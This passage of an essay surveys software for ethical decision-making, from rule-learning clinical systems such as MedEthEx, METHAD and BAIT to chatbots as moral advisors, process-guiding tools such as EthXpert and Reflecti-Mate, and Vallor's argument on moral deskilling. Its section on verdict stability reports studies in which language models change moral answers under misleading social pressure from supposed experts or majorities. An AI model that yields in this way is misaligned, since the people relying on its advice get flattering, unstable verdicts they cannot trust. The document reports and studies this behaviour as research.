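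Conitzer argues that software for matching patients with donors is more transparent than a person, who may be biased without knowing it or may take a bribe. The software cannot be bribed, and anyone with access to it can test it on thousands of invented patients. But if doctors can overrule it whenever they like, their biases return. Conitzer suggests allowing them to overrule it only by a large majority.

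Conitzer claims only that people cannot always step in when a moral decision comes up, not that the benefits outweigh the dangers in any of these examples. Nobody has a mathematical theory of ethics that most people accept, so Conitzer thinks the most promising approach for now is for machines to learn from human moral decisions. Several research groups have tried this in medicine.

### Learning a rule from one ethicist

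*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) was written by an ethicist and two computer scientists who hoped that making ethics computable would benefit ethics as well as AI. Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with one type of dilemma, in which a mentally competent patient refuses a treatment that would help and the staff have to decide whether to accept the refusal or challenge it.

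*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains how the program learned. A medical ethicist scored each possible response on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and then marked the right response. A technique called inductive logic programming searched for a rule that reproduced all of the ethicist's answers.

An invented example shows the principle. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation of a duty to +2 for fulfilling it completely. A patient refuses antibiotics for an infected leg because his neighbour told him that they destroy the kidneys. Accepting the refusal scores +1 for autonomy, because the patient is competent but misinformed, and −2 for both avoiding harm and doing good, because he will probably lose the leg. Challenging it scores −1 for autonomy and +2 for both avoiding harm and doing good. Challenging is 2 points worse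 for autonomy and 4 points better for each of the other two, while justice is the same either way. The ethicist marks "challenge" as right and goes on to three more cases.

| Case | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Ethicist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misinformed patient refuses antibiotics that would save his leg | −2 | +4 | +4 | Challenge |
| 2. Well-informed patient refuses chemotherapy that would add a few weeks of life | −4 | 0 | +2 | Accept |
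| 3. Well-informed patient refuses a life-saving transfusion for religious reasons | −4 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
| 4. Misinformed patient refuses a cream for a mild rash | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |

After two cases, the program could use the rule "challenge if the refusal would do serious harm", but case 3 rules that out. "Challenge if the patient is misinformed" fits the first three cases but fails on case 4. All four cases fit the rule "challenge if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and would do serious harm". The program will then recommend challenging another patient who misreads a leaflet and refuses a drug that would probably prevent a stroke.

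The ethicist may never have stated this rule, and anyone can now read and dispute it. But the ethicist had already made much of the moral judgement when scoring the cases, by deciding that a misinformed refusal deserves +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The four cases also leave open what to do when the harm is moderate.

MedEthEx needed a definite answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* concludes that it could only approximate what its own trainer would say, even though ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. A defender could reply that a hospital with a single ethicist has the same problem, but that ethicist can at least change her mind after talking to a colleague.

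### METHAD and agreement with ethicists

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a hospital algorithm that is based on three principles of medical ethics and covers more kinds of case. The user enters twenty facts about a case, including how the treatment would affect the length and quality of the patient's life, how likely each effect is, whether the patient can make decisions, and how well any written instructions fit the situation.

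The facts go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts, others for principles such as autonomy. Suppose that "able to decide" is connected to autonomy with a weight of 0.8, and "is an adult" with a weight of 0.4. For a competent adult, both facts have the value 1, so the autonomy node receives 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. An S-shaped function then converts this into a number between 0 and 1. With the common logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), the result is about 0.77. The node passes this value to the nodes it influences, and the computer repeats the process until the numbers settle. The value of the final node is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

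Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them, adds a few random changes and repeats. The answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely say. The team considered two other sources but rejected court rulings because the law and ethics do not always agree, and surveys of the public because they cannot include enough detail about each case.

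They then trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third. They repeated this with three different splits and averaged ten trained models for each. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Agreement on test cases was 92% when a patient refused treatment but only 60% when someone asked for or received futile treatment. It was 27% for mental health, though there were only three such cases.

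The most instructive mistake involved competent patients who refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. METHAD's scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many training cases had paired large benefits and few side effects with treatment, and the weights did not reflect that a competent refusal can override these factors. The team added more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

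They could correct this mistake because most ethicists agree on the answer, but disputed cases have no agreed answer to check the system against. Meier and colleagues accept that even ethics committees' decisions are not objectively right, and say that METHAD should reproduce the advice such committees typically give. This aim is modest, but the system could still be useful. They suggest using it to train students and to give informal guidance in cases too minor for a committee.

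Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, contrast clinical ethics with diagnostic imaging, where a good decision detects cancer if and only if the patient has it. They argue that accuracy is only one of two goals in clinical ethics. They favour using ethical decision support systems as an aid, with weights that the user can see.

The choice of principles can also be disputed. Meier and colleagues left out justice, the fourth of the standard principles, because countries disagree about it. Britain's health service considers how much benefit each treatment brings for its cost, while the United States traditionally leaves more to individuals. METHAD therefore does not take into account whether another patient needs the same bed. In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) compare METHAD with a rival moral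 model, ADC. In *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, Dutta Roy (2025) proposes a system that combines principles with comparison to model cases and attention to patients' stories, and demonstrates it on an end-of-life decision and a case of conjoined twins. Combining approaches makes the system less likely to overlook something, but someone still has to decide what happens when the approaches conflict.

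A defender of METHAD can reply that human ethicists choose their principles too, and that hospitals can inspect and change METHAD's connections. This is a good answer for a hospital with the staff to do it, but a patient's family would have to rely on the settings the hospital chose.

*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* reviewed 44 papers on the wider debate. One argument in favour was that better predictions of what patients would want could increase their autonomy, for instance when relatives decide for someone who cannot. Opponents feared that reducing ethics to statistical correlations would limit autonomy, and that AI would repeat existing biases. The review also found too little discussion of justice, explainability and how people interact with the systems.

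### BAIT and the judgement of a group

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) comes from Councyl, a start-up at Delft University of Technology. It learns from a group of experts without asking them to score any duties. Ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues adapted it from discrete choice models, which economists use to predict what consumers will buy (*BAIT*, 2021).

One of its uses is for premature babies with necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease. When medical treatment fails, doctors must choose between surgery and comfort care. According to *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, up to half of the babies may die around the time of the operation, and survivors can have lasting bowel problems or delayed development. The doctors must first establish whether each option is ethically impermissible, permissible or obligatory. The method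 was first tried in a single hospital, and *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* extended it to hospitals nationwide.

The developers describe hypothetical babies, systematically varying the relevant facts, and each doctor chooses surgery or comfort care for each baby. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the choices. For example, the model might give surgery a starting score of 1.5, subtract 1 if there is severe bleeding in the brain, and subtract 0.5 if the parents have doubts. The logistic function from the METHAD example turns the score into a percentage. A baby with neither problem scores 1.5, so about 82% of the doctors would operate. If the parents have doubts, the figure is 73%. If there is also severe bleeding, the score is 0 and the figure is 50%.

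The clinic manager chose the weights directly, but that isn't necessary. With BAIT, a group of experienced managers would choose what to do about thirty invented nurses, and the model would work out how much weight their choices gave to each factor. The managers might be surprised by the weights.

The percentage can obscure how the doctors disagree. A figure of 50% could mean that every doctor is torn, or that half are firmly in favour of surgery and half firmly against. If half the doctors always follow the parents' wishes and the other half ignore them, a single set of weights will give those wishes a moderate influence, which none of the doctors thinks is right. A defender of BAIT could reply that it at least shows that the experts are divided, and that a statistician could fit separate models for separate groups or the hospital could ask the doctors how they disagree.

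Even a perfect model of this kind only predicts what the doctors would do. If 82% of them would operate, the other 18% may still be right. *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* compares BAIT's choices with the treatment that babies received. This tests how well BAIT imitates doctors, but not whether the doctors chose well.

Yildiz (2021) surveyed BAIT users at a consulting company and two hospitals for *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis written with Councyl. Most felt fairly autonomous when using BAIT, but they rated the importance of autonomy higher than the autonomy they felt. The sample was too small for firm conclusions. Yildiz also notes that BAIT could be developed to carry out decisions itself, with the user only supervising.

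### Language models as moral experts

MedEthEx, METHAD and BAIT all require someone to decide in advance which facts matter. Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, let anyone type in a situation and get a short moral verdict without this step. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* still cites it as an example of an artificial moral advisor, but people with moral questions now go to general chatbots, which also give reasons and answer follow-up questions.

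Many people like the moral advice these systems give. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better. But the study used only ten pairs of evaluations, and undergraduates wrote the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result to writing style.

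In the first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants, although The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* notes that the differences were small. The second study compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". On 50 dilemmas from the column, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

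This is good evidence that GPT-4o could write moral advice that the public respects at least as much as a leading ethicist's. It is weaker evidence that the advice was better, because the raters could not see what happened to anyone who followed it. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) has the same limitation. It compared GPT-4 with the same column by how useful the advice seemed to online participants, business students and a panel of experts. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such comparisons because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. That difficulty also affects any attempt to rank Appiah against another philosopher.

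Researchers also test whether models can predict people's moral judgements. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared how two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 situations with the average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better.

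A high correlation only requires the ratings to rise and fall together. If people rate three actions 4, 5 and 6 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but two of the model's three ratings are wrong by 3 points. Whether this matters depends on what the model is used for. This model would rank the clinic manager's options in the same order as most people would, but it would exaggerate how bad the worst one is.

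### Whether the verdicts stay the same

One of the main attractions of the artificial moral advisor was that it would always give the same advice when given the same criteria and facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how far this is true of chatbots. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault, then judged the same conflicts again after various changes.

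- With no changes at all, the models disagreed with themselves in 4 to 13% of cases.
- Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that normal variation.
- Retelling the story from a different point of view, for instance in the third person, altered 24.3%.
- If the writer added that most people thought they had overreacted, the models blamed the writer more. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often backfired.

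Changing the instructions had the largest effect. The researchers had the models explain before giving a verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or supplied only the story. In a sample of 1,200 versions, a model gave the same verdict under all three arrangements 35.7% of the time.

This figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", the least stable kind. Another model also had to sort the free-form answers into categories, and two human judges agreed on only 66% of those answers. But agreement was only 67.6% between the arrangements that required a fixed category, so the sorting explains only part of the disagreement. The verdict the clinic manager gets might therefore depend on whether the software company's engineers put the explanation or the verdict first.

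Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how social pressure affects nine GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral models. They asked the models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favoured one of them. On factual questions, strong pressure towards the right answer corrected 40% of wrong answers, while pressure towards the wrong answer overturned 32% of right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models could not tell good moral pressure from bad.

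Part of this has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If their own answers had almost no relation to the benchmark's, pressure towards its answers and pressure away from them would work equally well. The results show more clearly that pressure changes moral answers and that models differ greatly in how often they give way. Misleading pressure overturned 13% of GPT-4o's moral answers that had matched the benchmark and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's. The models gave way more often in both directions when asked to reason step by step, and less often in both when told to ignore other people's opinions.

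All the models in these two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. But among the nine models Kim and Flanigan tested, the more capable ones resisted misleading pressure better only on factual questions.

Defenders of answer-giving systems can point out that people's moral judgements are unstable too, and that instability is easier to detect in software. A manager who hears the nurse's story a second time remembers their first answer, but a program can judge twenty versions of it independently, some from the nurse's point of view and some from the neighbour's. If it recommends reporting her in fourteen of them, it can show the manager that number and the versions that led to a different answer.

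## The case for systems that make users reason for themselves

A program can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju, the Uppsala researchers behind EthXpert, doubt that better programs will solve this. They come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, and begin by comparing ethics with usability. A designer who wants a readable screen can draw on research into eyesight and attention, and on established ways of testing a design. Designers can find principles and guidelines for ethics too, but the researchers think nobody can supply detailed answers that work. They argue that designers therefore also need skill in thinking through moral problems, and that software should help them acquire and use it.

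The rest of the argument is psychological. People tend to settle moral problems heteronomously, for instance by fixing on one principle and ignoring the others. In *Simulation and support in ethical decision making*, Kavathatzopoulos adds that people find it harder to think critically about moral problems than technical ones, because they confuse their feelings and goals with the method for solving the problem. For example, an engineer may judge a colleague on a first impression but would never approve a bridge that way. If this is right, a tool that offers a verdict, or even a list of principles, gives users something else to fix on instead of reasoning for themselves.

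The same paper sets out seven features for a support system. Users must not be able to treat it as a moral authority, and it must not present ready-made principles or values. It should help users let go of fixed ideas, organise the facts, weigh values and work systematically. It should also force them to justify their decisions in terms of the interests and values at stake.

The claim that nobody has reliable answers is too strong for easy cases, such as the employee who looked up his ex-wife's address. The psychological argument does not depend on it, since a manager could accept a good answer as thoughtlessly as a bad one. But without that claim, the Uppsala group has to show that working through a case is worth the effort even when a decent answer is available.

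### EthXpert and the autonomy matrix

EthXpert takes its users through three steps, which they repeat as they discover more. The matrix at its centre is older than the software. Erlandsson and Kavathatzopoulos (2005), in *Autonomy method*, applied it to car navigation systems, the first of which demanded so much attention, especially for entering a new destination, that it was questionable to let them on the road. Suppose a manufacturer has such a system ready for sale. With invented details, the analysis might go like this:

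1. The user draws a network of everyone the decision affects and how they are related. The driver buys from the manufacturer, carries a passenger and shares the road with cyclists.
2. The user notes how each party's interests affect the others. The driver's wish to change destination on the move puts the cyclist at risk. The manufacturer wants to please the driver, but a widely reported crash would hurt sales.
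3. The user works out what each option would do to each interest.

| Interest | Allow typing on the move | Lock the keyboard on the move | Wait until voice entry works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: finding the way easily | Can change destination at once | Has to pull over or drive on lost | Keeps using paper maps |
| Passenger: arriving safely | In danger if the driver types, but could type instead | Safer, but cannot type either | Reads the map aloud |
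| Cyclist: drivers who watch the road | In danger from drivers looking at the screen | Safer, unless drivers stop in the cycle lane | In danger from drivers reading maps |
| Manufacturer: sales and reputation | Good sales until the first bad crash | Some complaints | A competitor sells first |

The passenger's row is the most useful because it leads to a new option. A lock would also stop passengers from typing, which they can do safely, so the keyboard could unlock whenever somebody is in the passenger seat. The user adds a column for that option and goes through the rows again, and may notice that a driver could fool the seat sensor with a heavy bag. Waiting also looks less safe than it did at first, because drivers would keep reading maps while driving.

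Unlike the clinic's program, which added up its scores, EthXpert does not combine the entries in its matrix into a total. The manufacturer's sales and the cyclist's safety stay in separate cells, and the user has to decide which matters more. EthXpert offers no theory for making that decision and recommends no option.

It also gives no signal that the analysis is finished. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju deliberately left one out because it might reassure users who had stopped too early. Without it, responsibility for doing the analysis properly stays with the users. Erlandsson and Kavathatzopoulos admit that users may then not know when to stop, since nobody can cover every aspect of a dilemma, and that many of the outcomes in the cells are unknown in advance. The work also grows quickly with the number of stakeholders. Four can affect one another in 12 ways (4 × 3), and twenty in 380.

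The user ends up with a document, so if the cyclists' association later complains, the manufacturer can look up whether it overlooked the association's point or considered and rejected it.

### How much a tool should supply

Other developers of process-guiding systems gave their users more to start from.

| Tool | Intended users | Where the analysis starts | What guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic Ethics | Computer professionals | The decision maker's obligations | The search for a compromise that the parties could have negotiated |
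| SoDIS | Computer professionals | Extensive background on the project and its stakeholders | Questions about known causes of moral problems |
| ETHOS | Anyone | The open moral questions in the case | Ethical theories, which the user applies to put numbers on the options |
| EthXpert | Anyone | A network of stakeholders | Only the procedure itself |

Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju call the other tools excellent for organising thought, but they object that comparing moral theories complicates an analysis without necessarily blocking anyone's first reaction. A manager could score the nurse's case under three theories and still be looking for the one that excuses her.

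SoDIS can include pointed questions because its designers know that its users build software. EthXpert is open to any subject, so it has no such questions. Its developers consider this a strength because a fixed list would narrow the range of issues users consider, but users also lose useful prompts. A clinic's version of SoDIS could include a question about whether the patient knows about the breach, which would require an answer even from a manager who had never thought of telling the patient. In EthXpert, the same manager would fill in an empty field for stakeholders, which is much easier to do badly.

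At the other extreme, Interoperable Europe's *ethical matrix* comes with ten preset principles, including privacy, transparency and "retaining human contacts". Members of a project team score how strongly a new technology would affect each of five groups on each principle, up to 5 for an effect that needs immediate attention. Scoring is quick, and two members can compare their scores in minutes, but a team that uses the matrix will probably not identify principles beyond those ten.

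Gotterbarn, who also worked on SoDIS, defends software that supplies the form of a decision and leaves the content to people. He is responding to the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who rejected what he called the "Morality Computer", a machine that takes in a description of a situation, applies moral rules and produces a decision. Winograd compared ethics to a troupe of jugglers, in which everyone's move changes the situation for the others. Gotterbarn agrees that the computer should not decide, but points out that people, like jugglers, get distracted and may leave out an important stakeholder or a whole step. His institute therefore automated two existing procedures, Paramedic and Resolvedd, so that users would not skip parts of them.

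Mathieson (2007), in *Towards a Design Science of Ethical Decision Support*, proposes a system for people who want to be ethical but have never worked out what that means or how to make decisions consistent with it. The system would guide individuals or groups to decisions that reflect their underlying values. *Designing a Moral Dilemma Support System* identifies features that would help people understand a dilemma, choose a response and explain their analysis, taking into account the effects of emotions and of information about other people.

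The Uppsala researchers would probably be warier of a person's underlying values, since the person may be fixated on them. But they cannot dismiss emotions altogether. Kavathatzopoulos (2014), in *Independent Agents and Ethics*, cites neuropsychological research that found emotions necessary for rational decisions. A tool that blocked every gut reaction would also block the experienced manager's feeling that something about the nurse's story is wrong.

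### What the evaluations measured

Several groups used EthXpert to analyse the design of IT systems. They found stakeholders and interests that their previous analyses had missed, and some groups particularly liked being able to work on a problem together. Almost all participants thought the procedure was a good way to acquire ethical skills, although they criticised the interface. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because people who look at a problem a second time usually find something new even without software.

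Laaksoharju's thesis, *Let us be philosophers!*, has a better comparison. It reports two studies of the Uppsala tool, both with favourable results. The tool helped users take more of a moral problem into account than an equivalent pen-and-paper method did, so the advantage probably came from the software and not merely from having a procedure. The difference was statistically significant, but a significant difference can be small.

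In *Computers as tools for ethical decision making*, also an Uppsala thesis, Rick (2015) prototyped and tested three approaches to such a tool. The result was more tentative, an "indication" that software can offer benefits over pen and paper. The likely reason is that computers, as Kavathatzopoulos points out, are much better than people at systematic work. Unlike a sheet of paper, software can quickly recombine what the user has entered and point out a missing value or an option nobody has considered.

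Robbins, Wallace and Puka (2004), in *Supporting ethical problem solving*, tested a web-based aid that summarised and simplified much of moral philosophy, the kind of content that the Uppsala group leaves out. In a laboratory, students wrote a solution to a case about personal information and revised it as they saw fit, some with the aid and some without. Those with the aid more often identified privacy as the main issue and more often discussed respect for equal individual rights. Results for other philosophical concepts were mixed.

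Some of this could be copying, since students who have just read about rights are likely to write about rights. Spotting the main issue is harder to explain as copying, so the experiment is modest evidence against the view that theory gets in the way. The researchers also recorded each student's route through the pages as a tree, a diagram of which pages led to which. The trees of the two groups did not differ. The aid apparently changed what students wrote without changing how they explored the problem, although clicks are a crude measure of what students were thinking.

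Whether results like these count as success depends on what a tool is for. In *Evaluating Ethical Tools*, Moula and Sandin (2015) argue that an ethical tool should be judged by how well it achieves its assigned purpose, and they consider comprehensiveness and user-friendliness crucial for every such tool. By this standard, the Uppsala tool does well on comprehensiveness and less well on user-friendliness. But these studies measured what people considered, not whether they decided better, and the clinic's patients would care more about the manager's decision than about the length of the analysis. A manager who lists forty stakeholders might even pay less attention to the neighbour.

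Defenders can reply that nobody can weigh an interest they have not noticed. In the clinic example, the program's ranking reversed as soon as the manager thought of the housebound patient. Considering more people can therefore matter, but adding ten more names might change nothing. A more demanding test would be to show finished analyses to the people in them. If the nurse and the neighbour both found their interests fairly described, that would be better evidence than the number of rows, even if they disagreed about the right decision.

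Laaksoharju and Kavathatzopoulos tried to measure the reasoning itself. They designed a simulated world in which users make rules for virtual stakeholders, who protest if the rules do not suit them. The program could record how long a user takes to decide, how many questions the user asks and whether the questions are coherent. The researchers sensibly treated it as an open question whether these could be signs of autonomous reasoning, since a long pause may come from an interruption rather than deep thought.

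### The Socratic assistant

A form puts the same questions to everyone, while a conversation can respond to what the user has just written. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose AI that improves people's moral capacities through dialogue. They contrast it with "exhaustive enhancement", in which people leave their moral decisions to a machine and simply obey. They give five reasons against that:

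- People do not agree on which moral theory the machine should follow.
- Designers make mistakes, and hardware fails.
- Computers cannot make moral judgements, because they lack the emotional sensitivity to recognise what matters in a new situation.
- Moral progress needs dissent, and obedience leaves no room for it.
- It would mean the death of morality.

Lara and Deckers illustrate the third reason with a man called Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday. On an island he finds animals that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species, and he decides to cook them. As he is about to drop them into boiling water, they speak to him, and he might be touched and change his mind. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on advising him to treat the animals as mussels, because it relies on criteria that someone specified in advance.

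That is a fair description of the clinic's weighted-score program but not of today's language models, which would almost certainly take a talking mussel into account if Geoff mentioned it. A chatbot that has only what the user types still depends on what the user notices, so prompting the user to look again can be more useful than giving a quick verdict based on an incomplete description.

In the clinic, a Socratic assistant might ask the manager what makes a breach "serious", and then whether the receptionist's breach last year was serious in the same sense. If the manager answered that the receptionist had been merely nosy while the nurse was worried, the assistant could ask whether the neighbour would see the difference. It would never need to give its own verdict on the nurse. Kavathatzopoulos similarly says that the original Socratic dialogues aimed to create doubt, because a person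 who has thrown out false ideas is in a better position to find the right solution. A Socratic question tests a consideration the user already relies on, whereas EthXpert's matrix adds new ones.

Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teachers, but only if it strengthened their ability to decide reflectively for themselves instead of directly influencing their behaviour. Nautilus said the assistant, also called SocrAI, had not yet been commercially developed, though some companies had contacted Lara about it.

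A general chatbot can question users Socratically on request, but the arrangement is fragile. Unlike EthXpert, which contains no verdicts, the chatbot can give one as soon as a tired manager types "just tell me what to do".

### Chatbots that withhold their opinions

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asks questions and offers no views or solutions. The 128 participants were facing major personal decisions, not necessarily moral ones. They first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to one of two chatbots for at least ten turns.

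Reflecti-Mate sorts a user's thoughts into internal ones (feelings and values), external ones (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential ones (lessons from the past). For each category it calculates a score that measures how much attention the user has given it:

score = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

Suppose someone considering a job abroad writes five thoughts about feelings with two supporting details, three about practical matters with one detail, and one about an earlier move with none. Adding thoughts and details gives scores of 7, 4 and 1. The chatbot would broaden the discussion by asking about past experience, the category with the lowest score, or deepen it by asking for more about a thought with little support. It chooses between the two partly at random and updates the scores after each reply.

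The other chatbot ran on the same language model and had the same general aims, but kept no scores. Its users mostly wrote in analytical language and came to sound alike. Reflecti-Mate's users varied more from person to person, combined reasoning with feeling and intuition more often, and felt better supported in seeing the whole decision. The researchers measured language by counting types of words, and nobody made a decision during the study, so it cannot show whether anyone chose better. Both chatbots asked questions, so we also cannot tell how either would compare with one that gives advice.

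It does show that questions steer users, since the two chatbots led people to think about their decisions in different ways even though neither was designed to recommend an option. This is a problem for the claim that a process-guiding system does not influence the user's judgement. EthXpert also steers users, by organising everything around stakeholders and their interests. If the neighbour never finds out about the breach, a manager may struggle to say which of the neighbour's interests it harmed, although many people would say that the nurse wronged him. Users can enter his right to privacy as an interest, but only if they think of it themselves.

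A question can be harder to resist than a recommendation because its assumptions are less visible. "What would losing her job do to the nurse?" and "What does the neighbour have a right to know?" are both reasonable questions, but a manager who is asked only the first will probably be more lenient.

The follow-up study, *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026), examined whether the chatbot had good grounds for changing the subject. Whenever the chatbot was about to do so, it paused, described the imbalance it had detected, and asked the user to explain it and choose what to discuss next. The 62 participants did this 232 times. In 28% of cases they said they had deliberately concentrated on what mattered most. In 20% they diagnosed a habit of their own, such as rationalising negative emotions to avoid confronting them, and in 14% they named an emotion or need (one wrote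 only "Guilt"). They rejected the chatbot's description in only 4% of cases.

The description was therefore usually acceptable, but the original chatbot would have treated all these users as fixated. A manager who writes only about the neighbour's privacy may have concluded that it outweighs everything else, or may be avoiding the thought of the nurse losing her job. The scores would be identical. (The percentages are approximate, since one researcher classified all the answers and four language models agreed with that classification only moderately.)

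Pausing to explain the change of subject is a good answer to hidden steering, because users can see what the chatbot is doing and object. But it takes time, and it can't remove the steering, since someone still chose the three categories. It also lets a user who is avoiding something keep avoiding it. More generally, every way of helping someone think has some influence, even a colleague's raised eyebrow, so designers of process-guiding systems can't claim neutrality. A question usually leaves the user more to work out than a verdict does, but that is a difference of degree.

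### Rationalisation and time

If Haidt is right that people usually judge first and reason afterwards, a manager who likes the nurse may have decided before opening EthXpert. The manager could then add rows for the housebound patient, the overworked colleagues and the nurse's children, but only one row for the neighbour. The software would turn a preference into several pages of careful-looking analysis. Kavathatzopoulos and Laaksoharju even mention as an advantage that the document can vindicate the user's choices.

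The Reflecti-Mate study hints that this could be common. Before they started, participants rated how clear they were about their decision, with a median of 4 out of 5. Many of them may have wanted help thinking about a choice they had already largely made.

A written analysis is at least easier to challenge than a feeling. Someone who reads the manager's matrix can ask why the neighbour has only one row, and the manager had to write down how a warning would affect the neighbour. This check works only if someone else reads the matrix. Having several people work on it from the start would be safer, provided they are not all biased in the nurse's favour.

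Dutch hospitals and care homes use a version of this without software. In moral case deliberation, staff discuss a real case that one of them has experienced, with a trained facilitator who gives no advice on it. Participants question one another's views instead of defending their own. *Developing a ‘moral compass tool’ based on moral case deliberations* (Hartman, Metselaar and colleagues, 2019) reports evaluations which found that participants liked the sessions and that the sessions improved decision-making processes and cooperation between professions. Unlike a blank matrix, a colleague can also bring up something the manager did not know.

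A session takes one or two hours and has room for about 8 to 12 people, so a single case uses between 8 and 24 working hours, plus the facilitator's time. Erlandsson and Kavathatzopoulos concede that the autonomy matrix also takes more time and effort than a heteronomous approach. Few clinics could spare that much time for every odd entry in an access log.

One response is to keep the full procedure for difficult cases, although someone then has to recognise which cases are difficult. Another is to reuse what earlier deliberations have taught. A large Dutch care organisation asked Hartman and colleagues for a tool that staff could use more spontaneously, based on what a series of group deliberations had taught about how far to respect clients' autonomy, a recurring problem. The researchers concluded that such a tool should start from a real situation that troubles the user, prompt questions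 about the user's own moral concepts and routines, introduce other perspectives, and include the details of the context. They meant it to supplement the group deliberations.

Kavathatzopoulos also suggests storing the information from one case for use in similar ones. The clinic manager could then open last year's analysis of the receptionist's breach and find most of the rows already filled in. This would save an afternoon, but it would also make it tempting to change the name and leave the rest.

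## The argument that automating moral judgement erodes it

A manager who copies last year's analysis saves an afternoon, and also misses an afternoon's practice at thinking through what other people are owed. One missed afternoon hardly matters. Shannon Vallor's worry is about people who miss nearly all of them. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, first made the argument about soldiers who work with drones and automated weapons, and extended it in 2015 to social media and social robots. It goes roughly like this:

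1. Practical wisdom depends on moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill only by practising it repeatedly under the right conditions.
3. Automating moral decisions takes away occasions for that practice.
4. People who rely on the automation will therefore lose their moral skill, or never acquire it.

Vallor adds that this would be bad even if the machines decided well. That is a claim about value, and someone could accept all four steps of the argument and still think that good decisions were worth the loss.

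### Habituation

"Practical wisdom" translates Aristotle's word *phronesis*. In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, Vallor describes it as a combination of moral understanding, perceptiveness, appropriate emotions, perspective, imagination, deliberation and choice.

Moral skill is the know-how part of virtue. Vallor separates the two because Aristotle thought virtuous people must also choose the right act for its own sake, and from a settled character. A con man may be brilliant at sensing what frightened people need to hear, which is a moral skill of a sort, but he is not a good person. Virtue still requires the skill, because someone who means well but lacks it will keep going wrong.

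Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by habit, much as they acquire crafts. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first because an honest adult insists on it. With practice, the child learns what is good about honesty, and whom to tell, when, and how much. Curzer (2023) warns against taking "habit" too literally, because the actions that build character are chosen, unlike buckling a seatbelt without thinking. They resemble cabinet-making more than hammering. By this standard, a manager gets no practice in ethics by clicking "accept" on two hundred recommendations.

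The "right conditions" in the second premise include good role models, some initial motivation, and enough opportunities. Vallor also mentions learning from mistakes and being corrected by experts. This is a problem for the argument because moral decisions like the clinic manager's often provide very little feedback. If people rarely learn from their unaided decisions, automation would erode less skill than Vallor fears.

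### The machinists

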